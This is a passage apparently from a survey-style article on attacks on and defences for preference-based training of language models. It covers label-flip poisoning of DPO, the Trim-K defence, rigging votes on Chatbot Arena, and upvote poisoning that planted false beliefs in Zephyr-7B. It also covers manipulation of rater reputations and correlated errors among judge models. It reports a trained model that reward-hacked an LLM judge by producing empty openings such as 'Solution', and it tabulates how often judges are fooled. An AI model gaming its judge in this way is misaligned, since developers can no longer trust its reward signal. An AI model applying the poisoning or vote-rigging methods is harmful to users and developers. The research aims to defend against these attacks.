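The simplified form of DPO in which Yang and colleagues studied label flips uses a log-linear policy: the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where ψ is its list of features and θ the list of weights. Flipping the label of pair i then shifts the gradient by a fixed vector:

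v_i = o_i · β · Δψ_i

where o_i is the original label and Δψ_i is the difference between the two answers' features.

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights θ†. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. It is not zero, because honest training would move the weights away from there. Flipping a set A of labels changes the gradient at θ† to

g + Σ_{i∈A} v_i

The loss in this analysis is bowl-shaped, so training ends where the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore needs to find existing pairs whose vectors add up to −g. If their sum is a distance ε from −g, training ends within ε/m of θ†, where m is the loss's smallest curvature.

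This gives a minimum number of flips. Each v_i has length at most 2β, so the vectors of |A| flips can add up to a length of at most 2β|A|. To cancel all of g except a remainder of length ε, their sum must have a length of at least ‖g‖ − ε. So

|A| ≥ (‖g‖ − ε)/(2β)

With β = 0.1, ‖g‖ = 20 and ε = 0, the attacker has to flip at least 20/0.2 = 100 labels.

The loss is a sum over all pairs, so a dataset twice as large with the same mix of pairs has roughly twice the ‖g‖ and requires twice as many flips. The poisoned share is therefore a sensible measure for this kind of attack, unlike for the simple backdoors that needed about 250 documents at every model size. A small β gives much less protection than the formula seems to imply, because the preference pairs' own contribution to g shrinks along with β.

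One hundred flips would suffice only if all the vectors had the maximum length and pointed in the same direction. Yang and colleagues derived a stricter bound that accounts for direction. If no two vectors have a cosine above 0.1, the same attack needs at least 312 flips. But a large dataset probably contains some nearly identical pairs, which would bring the guaranteed minimum back to about 100.

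Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues also developed a fast approximate method, BMP-A. At each step, it picks the pair whose vector lines up most closely with the part of −g still missing. In a test with 50 pairs and a known solution of seven flips, it found all seven in about 0.14 milliseconds.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

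*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases a defence on the same vectors. The length of a flip's vector, s_i = β‖Δψ_i‖, does not depend on the label, so the defender can calculate it even for a pair the attacker has already flipped. The method, Trim-K, ranks all N pairs by this score, removes the K highest-scoring pairs and runs DPO on the rest, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. Trim-K removes the pairs whose labels would matter most if they were false, without trying to identify which labels are false.

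Soft-Trim-K keeps these K pairs but gives them less weight. The pair at rank r gets a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

where τ controls how gentle the trimming is. With the authors' settings of K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair has a weight of 0.09, a pair halfway down the list has 0.30, and the last has almost 1.

The resemblance to the trimmed mean is limited. Any hostile value that the trimmed mean keeps lies between two honest ones, so it can do no harm if the honest contributors all agree. Trim-K doesn't compare pairs with one another in this way. If the attacker flips K of the remaining pairs, all the flips stay in the data, and the defence limits the damage only because those pairs have lower scores.

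Trim-K leaves two errors in the gradient. Removing pairs changes what the model learns even if every label is true, and this is the trimming bias. The surviving attack is the effect of any flips among the remaining pairs. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores and δ the next highest score. With the loss now averaged over pairs instead of summed, Yang and colleagues prove that

trimming bias ≤ (Kδ + S)/N

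surviving attack ≤ Kδ/(N − K)

Without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N. The bound on the trimming bias includes S/N, so the total bound for Trim-K is never below the undefended worst case. For example, suppose there are 1,000 pairs and K = 100, with the top 100 pairs scoring 0.2 and the rest scoring 0.05. Then S = 20, and the undefended gradient can shift by at most 0.020. With Trim-K, the surviving attack is at most 0.0056, but the bias may be as high as 0.025, giving a total bound of 0.031.

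The formula therefore can't justify trimming. The case for trimming depends on the actual bias being smaller than the bound, below about 0.014 in this example. That is plausible, because the bound assumes that the gradients of the removed pairs all point in one direction and those of the remaining pairs all point in the opposite direction. It also assumes that each honest gradient has its maximum length, but at the start of training each has only half that length. Using the half length is enough to reduce the total in the example to 0.018, slightly below the undefended worst case. If the removed pairs have the same average gradient as the others, the bias is zero.

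Another drawback of trimming is that it removes the pairs with the highest scores, which contribute most to the curvature of the loss. In the example, the average squared score, which sets the overall curvature, falls from 0.00625 to 0.0025. With less curvature, the same gradient error moves the final weights farther. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested regularised versions, which add a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. The penalty restores curvature but introduces its own bias.

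### How trimming performed

The main test used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit replies. The policy was log-linear, with 384 features per answer taken from a small text model. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels, which the paper describes as a severe stress test, and the defender knew how many were flipped. The table shows how much each policy differs from one trained on clean labels with ordinary DPO, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In the column without an attack, the defender sets K to zero.

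| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-score flips | Targeted flips (BMP-A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
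| DPO corrected for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores, but those are the pairs it removes, so an attacker who knew the filter would not choose them. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K alone did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and discarded many honest pairs as well. The regularised version reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.118, but regularisation without trimming gave 0.130.

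Testing a defense against random errors can give a misleading picture of how it handles a targeted attack. The method that corrects for random noise did best against random flips, but under the targeted attack it was almost four times as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO. WDPO, designed for shifts in the population whose preferences the data reflects, did best against the targeted attack, but it was about 0.1 away from the clean policy in every column, including the one without an attack.

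None of these attacks was adapted to Trim-K. BMP-A selects flips that match the target gradient, whether or not the filter will remove them. An adaptive attacker would run the same search on only the 112,000 pairs that Trim-K keeps. Each flip would then have less effect, but all would survive and the filter would remove only honest pairs. The published search also ranks pairs by the size of the alignment and ignores its sign, so it can pick flips that push the gradient the wrong way. As Yang and colleagues note, their guarantees also cover attackers who know the defence, but the closed-form version of the guarantee is no better than the undefended worst case.

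They also tested smaller attacks on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The next table shows the HH-RLHF results. The divergence is between choices from only two answers, so the numbers are not comparable with those above.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO, regularised | Trim-K | Trim-K, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
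| 20% | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |

Trimming added almost nothing to regularisation on this dataset and only a little on the other two. Without regularisation, Trim-K did not beat undefended DPO on any of the three datasets at any share of flipped labels. Regularised Trim-K clearly helped only when the attacker flipped at least 20% of the labels, but the successful attacks on language models and reward models described above poisoned 10% or less.

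### Wrong guesses and lost information

The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, which a defender rarely knows. To test wrong guesses, Yang and colleagues fixed the attack at 20% and varied the defender's assumed share from 0 to 32%. On HH-RLHF, the divergence under plain Trim-K rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 at 32%. With regularisation it stayed between 0.063 and 0.064 for every guess, mostly because trimming was contributing very little rather than because the method is robust to a wrong K.

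They also picked the best K for each run by comparing the results with the clean policy, which a real defender would not have. In eight of nine runs, the best choice for plain Trim-K was to trim nothing. Guessing K too high does harm even when nobody attacks. In the large test, trimming 30% of a clean dataset moved the policy 0.018 away from the one trained on all the data, while Soft-Trim-K moved it only 0.007.

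This damage occurs because the two answers in a high-scoring pair differ greatly, so the model learns a lot from their labels. Trimming leaves pairs whose answers are more alike. On clean data, regularised Trim-K, which removes the highest-scoring pairs, did 0.0086 more damage than a version that removed the same number of pairs at random. Under the targeted attack, it did 0.0090 less. In this test, choosing pairs by score therefore did about as much harm on clean data as it prevented under attack.

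Average divergence may also fail to show what the model has lost through filtering. A refusal and a detailed harmful answer to the same request probably differ a lot in their features, so Trim-K would tend to remove such pairs early. The *SAFER* experiments suggest that a few hundred such pairs can change a reward model's safety score by nine points. A policy trained without them could still stay close to the clean policy on everyday Reddit questions.

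The text model produced crude features. In the large test, it gave both answers identical features in 35,256 pairs, or 22%, so those pairs had a score of zero. It read only the first 256 tokens of the prompt and answer combined, and many of these prompts probably filled that limit before the answer began. The 48,000 pairs that Trim-K removed were therefore 38% of those that could affect the policy.

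### From log-linear policies to language models

In a neural network, flipping a label still shifts the gradient by a vector that follows from the pair:

β · [∇log π(a|s) − ∇log π(a′|s)]

where a is the answer with the true preference and a′ the other. But this vector changes as the network learns, so a pair that looked harmless at the start may later have a large influence. The loss is also no longer bowl-shaped, and the proofs about where training ends do not apply.

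Yang and colleagues tested a small network with eight hidden units on top of fixed text features and fewer than 300 parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for regularised DPO and 0.115 for regularised Trim-K. The four methods ranked in the same order as in the large log-linear test. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence for regularised Trim-K to 0.106. These results are weak evidence about large language models, which have billions of parameters and learn their own features.

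In a language model, the score might also measure answer length. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers will often have larger gradients than short ones, and Trim-K could end up removing mainly pairs with long answers.

The assumption that attackers can only flip labels is another limitation. In *Best-of-Venom* and *The Alignment Illusion*, the attackers supplied the answers or images themselves. Such an attacker could choose pairs of answers similar enough to score below the cutoff and let the small differences add up over many pairs. The tests also used ordinary prompts, so they would not have revealed a backdoor. A harder test would use a full language model, let the attacker write 1% of the pairs with the cutoff in mind, and separately measure the model's behaviour when the trigger is present.

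## What changes when feedback comes from a crowd?

The guarantees for robust rules hold only while the hostile share f/n stays below some limit. On a website where anyone can sign up, f and n count accounts, and one person can open many of them, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If 80 honest people rate answers and one attacker rates them from 100 accounts, the attacker controls most of the ratings and can set even the median.

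Attackers can also manipulate paid rating work. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, describes attackers who submit the same random answers from many worker accounts. Honest workers then appear to be wrong, and the operator may reject their work. Checking that a human opened each account doesn't solve this. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) pointed to websites where attackers paid crowdworkers to create fake social network accounts.

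### Vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model a score ξ so that model A beats model B with probability e^{ξ_A}/(e^{ξ_A} + e^{ξ_B}). Each vote is a preference pair from a stranger, and reward models usually rely on the same formula, although the site uses the votes to rank models rather than train them.

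An attacker who wants to favour one model first has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, did this with simple classifiers based on the words in an answer. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models. The team then simulated an attacker on about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only when it thought the favoured model was one of the two being compared, so most of its prompts led to no vote.

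| Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The paper says that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but this is true of six of the eight one-place moves it lists among the top five models. Pushing GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125 votes.

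*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who votes on every pair, instead of wasting the prompts where the favoured model doesn't appear. If the favoured model ranks just below model B, a vote for model C over B helps the favoured model by lowering B's score. With 20,000 new votes, about 1.2% of the total, this strategy raised models by roughly ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who waited for the favoured model. It still gained five or six places when the favoured model never appeared. The paper also reports that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a ranking.

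Some attacks need no false votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) chose prompts that suited the favoured model and counted the honest preferences. On a dataset of about 100,000 votes, adding as many as 10,000 votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th. Checking raters' honesty can't catch this, because the model did give the better answers in Hungarian. Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting each group of prompts equally, but the operator has to guess which groups the attacker will use. Choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics worked almost as well as choosing them by language. The number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset, so in this attack the share of manipulated votes matters more than their number.

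All three studies used past votes and did not change the live rankings. In the paper by Huang and colleagues, the site's developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

### What account checks can do

An operator can't make these attacks impossible, but it can make them expensive. Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack that takes N actions as

⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

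where m is the number of actions the site allows per account, the brackets mean rounding up, and the three c terms are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. Without any checks, one account is enough and the attacker pays only for the classifier, about $440. Identity checks raise c_account and rate limits lower m. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts.

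The site can also refuse repeated prompts. The attacker then has to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, which brings the cost of the same attack to around $450,000. But a company promoting its own model has the most to gain from a better ranking, and it can recognize its model's answers more cheaply, either by logging everything the model writes and looking up each answer or by adding a hidden watermark.

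These checks affect honest users too. Some people may behave differently once they have to log in, and a low rate limit excludes the most active users.

Another option is to look for unusual voting behaviour. Huang and colleagues use past votes to estimate how an honest user would vote, and flag an account if its votes are less likely than those of 99% of simulated honest users. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the favoured model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking on those pairs. To detect attackers who copy the ranking, Huang and colleagues propose adding a little noise to the published version. More noise exposes more attackers but also makes the leaderboard less accurate. If each account saw different noise, an attacker with many accounts could average it out.

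Min and colleagues tested the same kind of check against their own attack. When the attacker cast about 20% of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. An attacker can also spread its votes over many accounts, so the researchers tried judging each vote separately and discarding those that contradicted a confident prediction. Even the strictest version let the attacker gain six or seven places. It would also discard many honest votes. If one model normally beats another 75% of the time, this version removes every vote for the second model, including those from the quarter of honest voters who prefer it.

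### Changing a model with upvotes

Many chatbots let users upvote or downvote answers, and some developers train on these ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested what an attacker can do with only prompts and votes. The attacker can't write the model's answers, so it has to get the model to produce a false one. A typical prompt tells the model to flip a coin and reply that a "wag" is an African animal that likes apples if the coin lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker upvotes the false reply and downvotes the true one.

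The coin flip matters because training on a vote changes a model most when the model is about equally likely to give either of two replies. If it were already certain to give the false reply, an upvote would change it little. OpenAI's GPT-5, used only to check this step, gave the false reply 43% of the time.

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, was then trained on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were poisoned. The trained model gave the false answer to 51% of multiple-choice questions about the invented creatures, up from 5%, although these questions did not mention a coin. This rose to 65% when the attacker had also added "What is a Wag?" to its prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The rate was still 73% with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, so the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. On a real service, everyone who used the updated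 model would get these answers.

The effect on open questions was much less consistent. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers to programming tasks. But it reverted to true answers about invented animals and financial news in every test with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them were poisoned. False answers reached 16% only in a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned. The paper describes the results with DPO as comparable, but its figures are far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones.

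Even so, 200 votes is a small number. If a developer accepted ten ratings from each account, the attacker would need 20 accounts. The developer also can't compare these ratings with anyone else's, because nobody else saw the same answers.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Operators that pay raters can avoid this problem by giving each item to several people. The standard way to combine their answers is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has fixed error rates, meaning a fixed probability of giving each answer for each true label. The operator knows neither the labels nor the error rates, so it estimates them in turn:

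1. Take the majority answer as a first guess at each label.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with these labels.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

When two labels are equally common and a rater is right with probability p on both, the rater's weight is log(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and can outvote five raters who are right 60% of the time, whose weights are 0.4 each. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. A rater who is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.4, so the operator treats each of their answers as evidence for the other label.

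Dawid–Skene works well against isolated liars. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared it with majority voting in a simulation where two of the twelve raters were adversarial. With five ratings per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. Without the adversarial raters, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

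Sybil accounts break the method because it assumes that raters make errors independently. Suppose seven honest raters are each right 70% of the time, and one attacker uses four accounts to give the wrong answer on every item. The majority answer is then correct only when at least six of the seven honest raters are right, which happens 33% of the time. The attacker's accounts match the majority on the other 67% of items, while an honest rater matches it on only 56%. Each hostile account therefore gets a weight of 0.71, and each honest one gets 0.24. The four hostile accounts have a total weight of 2.8 and the seven honest ones 1.7, so after a single update the attacker decides the answer to every item with 36% of the accounts.

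Some methods for combining numerical ratings also give more weight to workers whose ratings lie closer to the current estimates. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on one such method. In the paper's example, 38 workers had rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, the average error rose to 93.69. If that is the squared distance the attack was designed to maximise, the typical error was about ten points. One of the paper's defences splits the workers into groups, computes a weighted average for each group and takes the median of those averages.

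### Earning trust before using it

An attacker can build a reputation with honest answers and lie only on the items that matter to them. Suppose an attacker answers 1,000 items, gets 90% of them right, and then lies about 50 target items. Their overall accuracy falls only to 86%, and their weight from 2.2 to 1.8. An honest rater who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, so on those 50 items the attacker counts for more than two such raters. The reputation system does force the attacker to do substantial useful work first, by answering 900 items correctly. Questions with known answers don't expose the lies unless they cover the attacker's subject.

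Scores that change over time can be even more forgiving. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, multiply an evaluator's trust after each job by

1 + λ · (0.5 − d)

where d is the distance between its score and the consensus, as a fraction of the scale, and λ is a learning rate. Fixed limits keep the trust from growing or shrinking forever. If λ is 0.1, a perfect match adds 5% and a score at the opposite end of the scale takes away 5%, so one honest score roughly pays for one lie. Any score less than half the scale away from the consensus increases trust. An evaluator that is always four points off on a ten-point scale gains 1% each time and eventually reaches the same upper limit as an honest one.

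*RobustFed* (Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, 2021) applies reliability estimation to federated learning, treating each device as a worker and each model parameter as a task with an unknown true value. The server starts with the median as its estimate, uses each device's distance from the current estimate to estimate its reliability, and then updates the estimate. The server also removes devices with outlying reliability and takes earlier rounds into account.

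The method assumes that fewer than half of the devices are hostile and that all honest devices have similar data. Even if both assumptions hold, a server that scores reports higher the closer they are to the estimate would rate the slightly shifted reports in *A Little Is Enough* as unusually reliable, because they can be closer to the honest average than honest reports are.

### Raters who honestly disagree

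Estimating a rater's reliability also requires each question to have a correct answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which applies the idea to preference labels, states this assumption: "A latent true preference exists." For many prompts this is doubtful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. If most raters like detail, the model counts a preference for short answers as a mistake and gives the raters who hold it less weight on every other question too.

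A filter can't distinguish such a minority from a group of attackers by the ratings alone. If 40 of 50 accounts rate an answer 2 and ten rate it 8, a strict filter returns 2, which ignores the ten even if they are honest. A loose filter returns the average, 3.2, which counts the ten even if they all belong to one attacker. The midpoint, 2.6, is off by 0.6 in either case. This is the same error floor that applies to heterogeneous data, and finding out who owns the accounts might lower it.

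According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI selected raters by agreement in their 2022 paper, while Anthropic's researchers did not in their 2022 work, apart from banning a few raters whose data was very poor.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, which reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They see much of the inconsistency as a sign that people had no real opinion to report, which is a good reason to discount it. But they also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so removing these annotators does more than reduce noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise cites research showing that differences between labels often follow a pattern.

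Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model for whichever rater or group it serves worst. This protects minorities but also gives people a reason to pose as a minority. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters can sometimes get a result they prefer under this method by misreporting what they want.

### Raters who exaggerate

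Someone who misreports in this way isn't a Byzantine contributor in the usual sense, because they want the model to suit them rather than fail. Every rater may have the same motive, so it makes little sense to assume that only a minority will misreport.

Suppose five people rate how cautious a model should be on a scale from 1 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean and the median are both 4. If the last person reports 10 instead of 6, the mean rises to 4.8, which is closer to the 6 they want. The median stays at 4. No report from them can raise it, and a report below 4 would lower it. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, and the median of an odd number of reports has this property.

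When the operator uses the mean, the others have reason to respond. The three people who want 4 or less will report 1, and the two who want 5 or more will report 10. The mean is then 4.6, and none of them can do better by changing their report. The result isn't far from the honest average, but the operator has lost almost all information about what people think.

### Why the median's protection weakens in many dimensions

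Under the geometric median, every report pulls equally hard on the result, however extreme it is. If raters score a single quality, they can only pull the result up or down, so exaggerating gains them nothing. But feedback on a language model covers many qualities at once, and a rater can change the direction of the pull by exaggerating some of them.

Suppose people are deeply divided on one question and mostly agree on another. A small pull moves the result farther on the divisive question, because the distant reports on each side pull about equally hard wherever the result lies between them. On the other question, resistance grows as soon as the result moves. A rater who cares about both can therefore gain by overstating their view on the divisive question relative to the other.

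El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, give an example with three voters in which reporting honestly leaves the result up to 1.15 times as far from a voter's ideal as the best false report would. They also prove that this ratio has no upper limit in general. With many voters whose views come from a smooth distribution, the ratio is limited, but the limit rises the more the distribution stretches along some dimensions. They warn of a vicious cycle in which everyone exaggerates on the most divisive question, which increases the benefit of exaggerating, until the vote reflects only that question.

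The coordinate-wise median does better on this point, since no single voter can gain by misreporting, though a group of voters still can.

### What strategyproof feedback costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied raters who try to influence the trained model itself. In one of their examples, two raters judge two answers on two qualities. Answer a scores 1/2 on both, while answer b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. The first rater cares only about the first quality, and the second only about the second. The method picks the answer with the highest total benefit, based on what the raters report. If both are honest, the total is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so it picks a. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality by reporting weights of (1, −1), the total becomes 1/2 for a and stays at 3/4 for b, so the method picks b. The first rater's actual benefit rises from 1/2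 to 3/4, and the second rater's falls from 1/2 to zero.

A single strategic rater can provably make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. Strategyproof methods, which fully protect against this, can also perform badly. In the worst case, any such method with n raters achieves at most 1/n of the best possible average benefit, or 2% for 50 raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which states that a strategyproof rule must either always obey one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can be terrible for almost everyone.

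Their way around this is to accept a small incentive to lie. The method estimates each rater's weights from their labels, takes the median for each quality, and chooses the model that does best under a pessimistic reading of the remaining uncertainty. If each rater labels m pairs and there are d qualities, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/m). When the raters are honest, the average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most about

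√(d/n) + n · √(d/m)

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the labelled pairs cover the possible behaviours. The first term arises because the median differs from the average. The second means that if the number of raters doubles, each of them has to label four times as many pairs to keep that term the same. The factor of n remains even if all the raters want the same thing.

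The result also assumes that benefit is a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the trainer can adjust each quality independently. Real answers often require a choice between qualities, such as detail and brevity. Another assumption is that each rater is a separate person. In the example with ratings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the person who wants 6 can't move the median by exaggerating, but two extra accounts that also report 6 would raise it to 5, and four would raise it to 6.

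## What changes when AI systems give the feedback?

AI systems can contribute training signals by rating answers in place of people or by writing training data. They can also act as filters that screen what others contribute. One person with many accounts can outvote honest raters. A developer who collects a hundred ratings from the same judge model has a similar problem even without an attacker, because all the ratings share that model's mistakes.

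### One model is one contributor

Suppose three judge models each give the wrong verdict on 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, exactly two judges are wrong on 2.7% of answers and all three on 0.1%, so a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If they are all wrong on the same answers, the vote is wrong on 10%, no better than a single judge. A vote can even do worse than one judge. If each of the three pairs of judges is wrong together on a separate 5% of answers, each judge is still wrong on 10%, but the majority is wrong on 15%.

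Averaging scores has the same limit. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of n scores has an error variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ between judges' errors is 0.5, a hundred judges are about as accurate as two independent ones, and if ρ is 1, they are as accurate as one. Asking a single judge the same question a hundred times averages out the randomness in its answers but does not reduce its systematic errors.

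Robust aggregation can't correct an error that the judges share, because it only guarantees a result near the honest average. Judges with the same error give similar ratings, so the honest spread is small and the rule returns a value close to the wrong average. An attacker can exploit this without controlling any judges. If the judges are 100 copies of one model, an answer that exploits an error in one copy exploits it in the other 99, so the ratings can all be wrong even when no judge is compromised (f = 0).

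### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

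Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. On HELM, agreement was about two percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about five points higher when either model was one standard deviation more accurate. Using judges from several companies is therefore weak protection against shared errors. But better models also make fewer errors, so the number of shared errors may still fall as models improve.

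Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably pick the same ones too, so agreement above the random-choice baseline is weaker evidence that the models have the same flaws. Those shared wrong answers are still a problem for a developer who relies on a vote.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer but no unsupervised rule can recover it. The 98.4% is weak evidence that the group knows the answers, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.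 The vote gave every model equal weight, and a rule that favoured the best models could do better if the developer knew which they were.

A judge can also repeat the same wrong answer, so checking its consistency does not reliably reveal errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared an error, both usually repeated it when asked several times. The sample is small, and the overlap was not statistically significant in one comparison, which had only 12 shared errors.

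### Judges that favour related models

Shared errors also bias a judge towards models like itself. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the answer key for grading the others. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, another model is right on 70%, and both are right on 65%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks 9% of the other model's answers correct when they are wrong, and 5% wrong when they are correct. The model's measured accuracy is 65 + 9 = 74%, four points too high. It would be 78.5% for a close relative that shares 90% of these errors, and 100% for a model grading itself.

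Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. They recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and model against correct answers. Calibration can correct an average score, but training uses individual verdicts, and calibration doesn't reveal which of those are wrong.

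This experiment can't show whether judges also like their own writing style. Many developers already use a separate model as the judge to avoid self-preference, and the results suggest that model should also come from a different company.

### Answers that fool a judge

In 2025, researchers trained a model on reasoning problems, using the language model Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge saw the question, a correct reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. The training run collapsed. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The model found this weakness without an attacker, because the judge rewarded those openings. In October 2026, Google described a related accident, in which a model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts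 after its developers applied a penalty by mistake.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed up the collapsed run by testing ten empty responses on five sets of reasoning questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution" in several languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them as correct. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for a single response on any one set of questions.

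| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (trained against the attack) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models are now old, and newer judges may do better. But an attacker only needs the judge to fail in its worst case. Claude 4 accepted fewer than 5% of the empty responses on grade-school arithmetic, but it accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time on a set of high-school mathematics problems.

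One possible cause is that a judge solves the problem itself instead of assessing the response. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, traces one such vulnerability to this tendency and notes that it is stronger in larger models. Consistent with this explanation, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 87.6% to zero on arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the high-school problems. On open-ended reasoning questions, the error fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge can't assess answers to many such questions without seeing the question.

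Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the average error from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The test changed both the prompt and the number of verdicts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of voting. Still, there was little reason to expect much from the vote, because all five verdicts were samples from one model and therefore from a single contributor.

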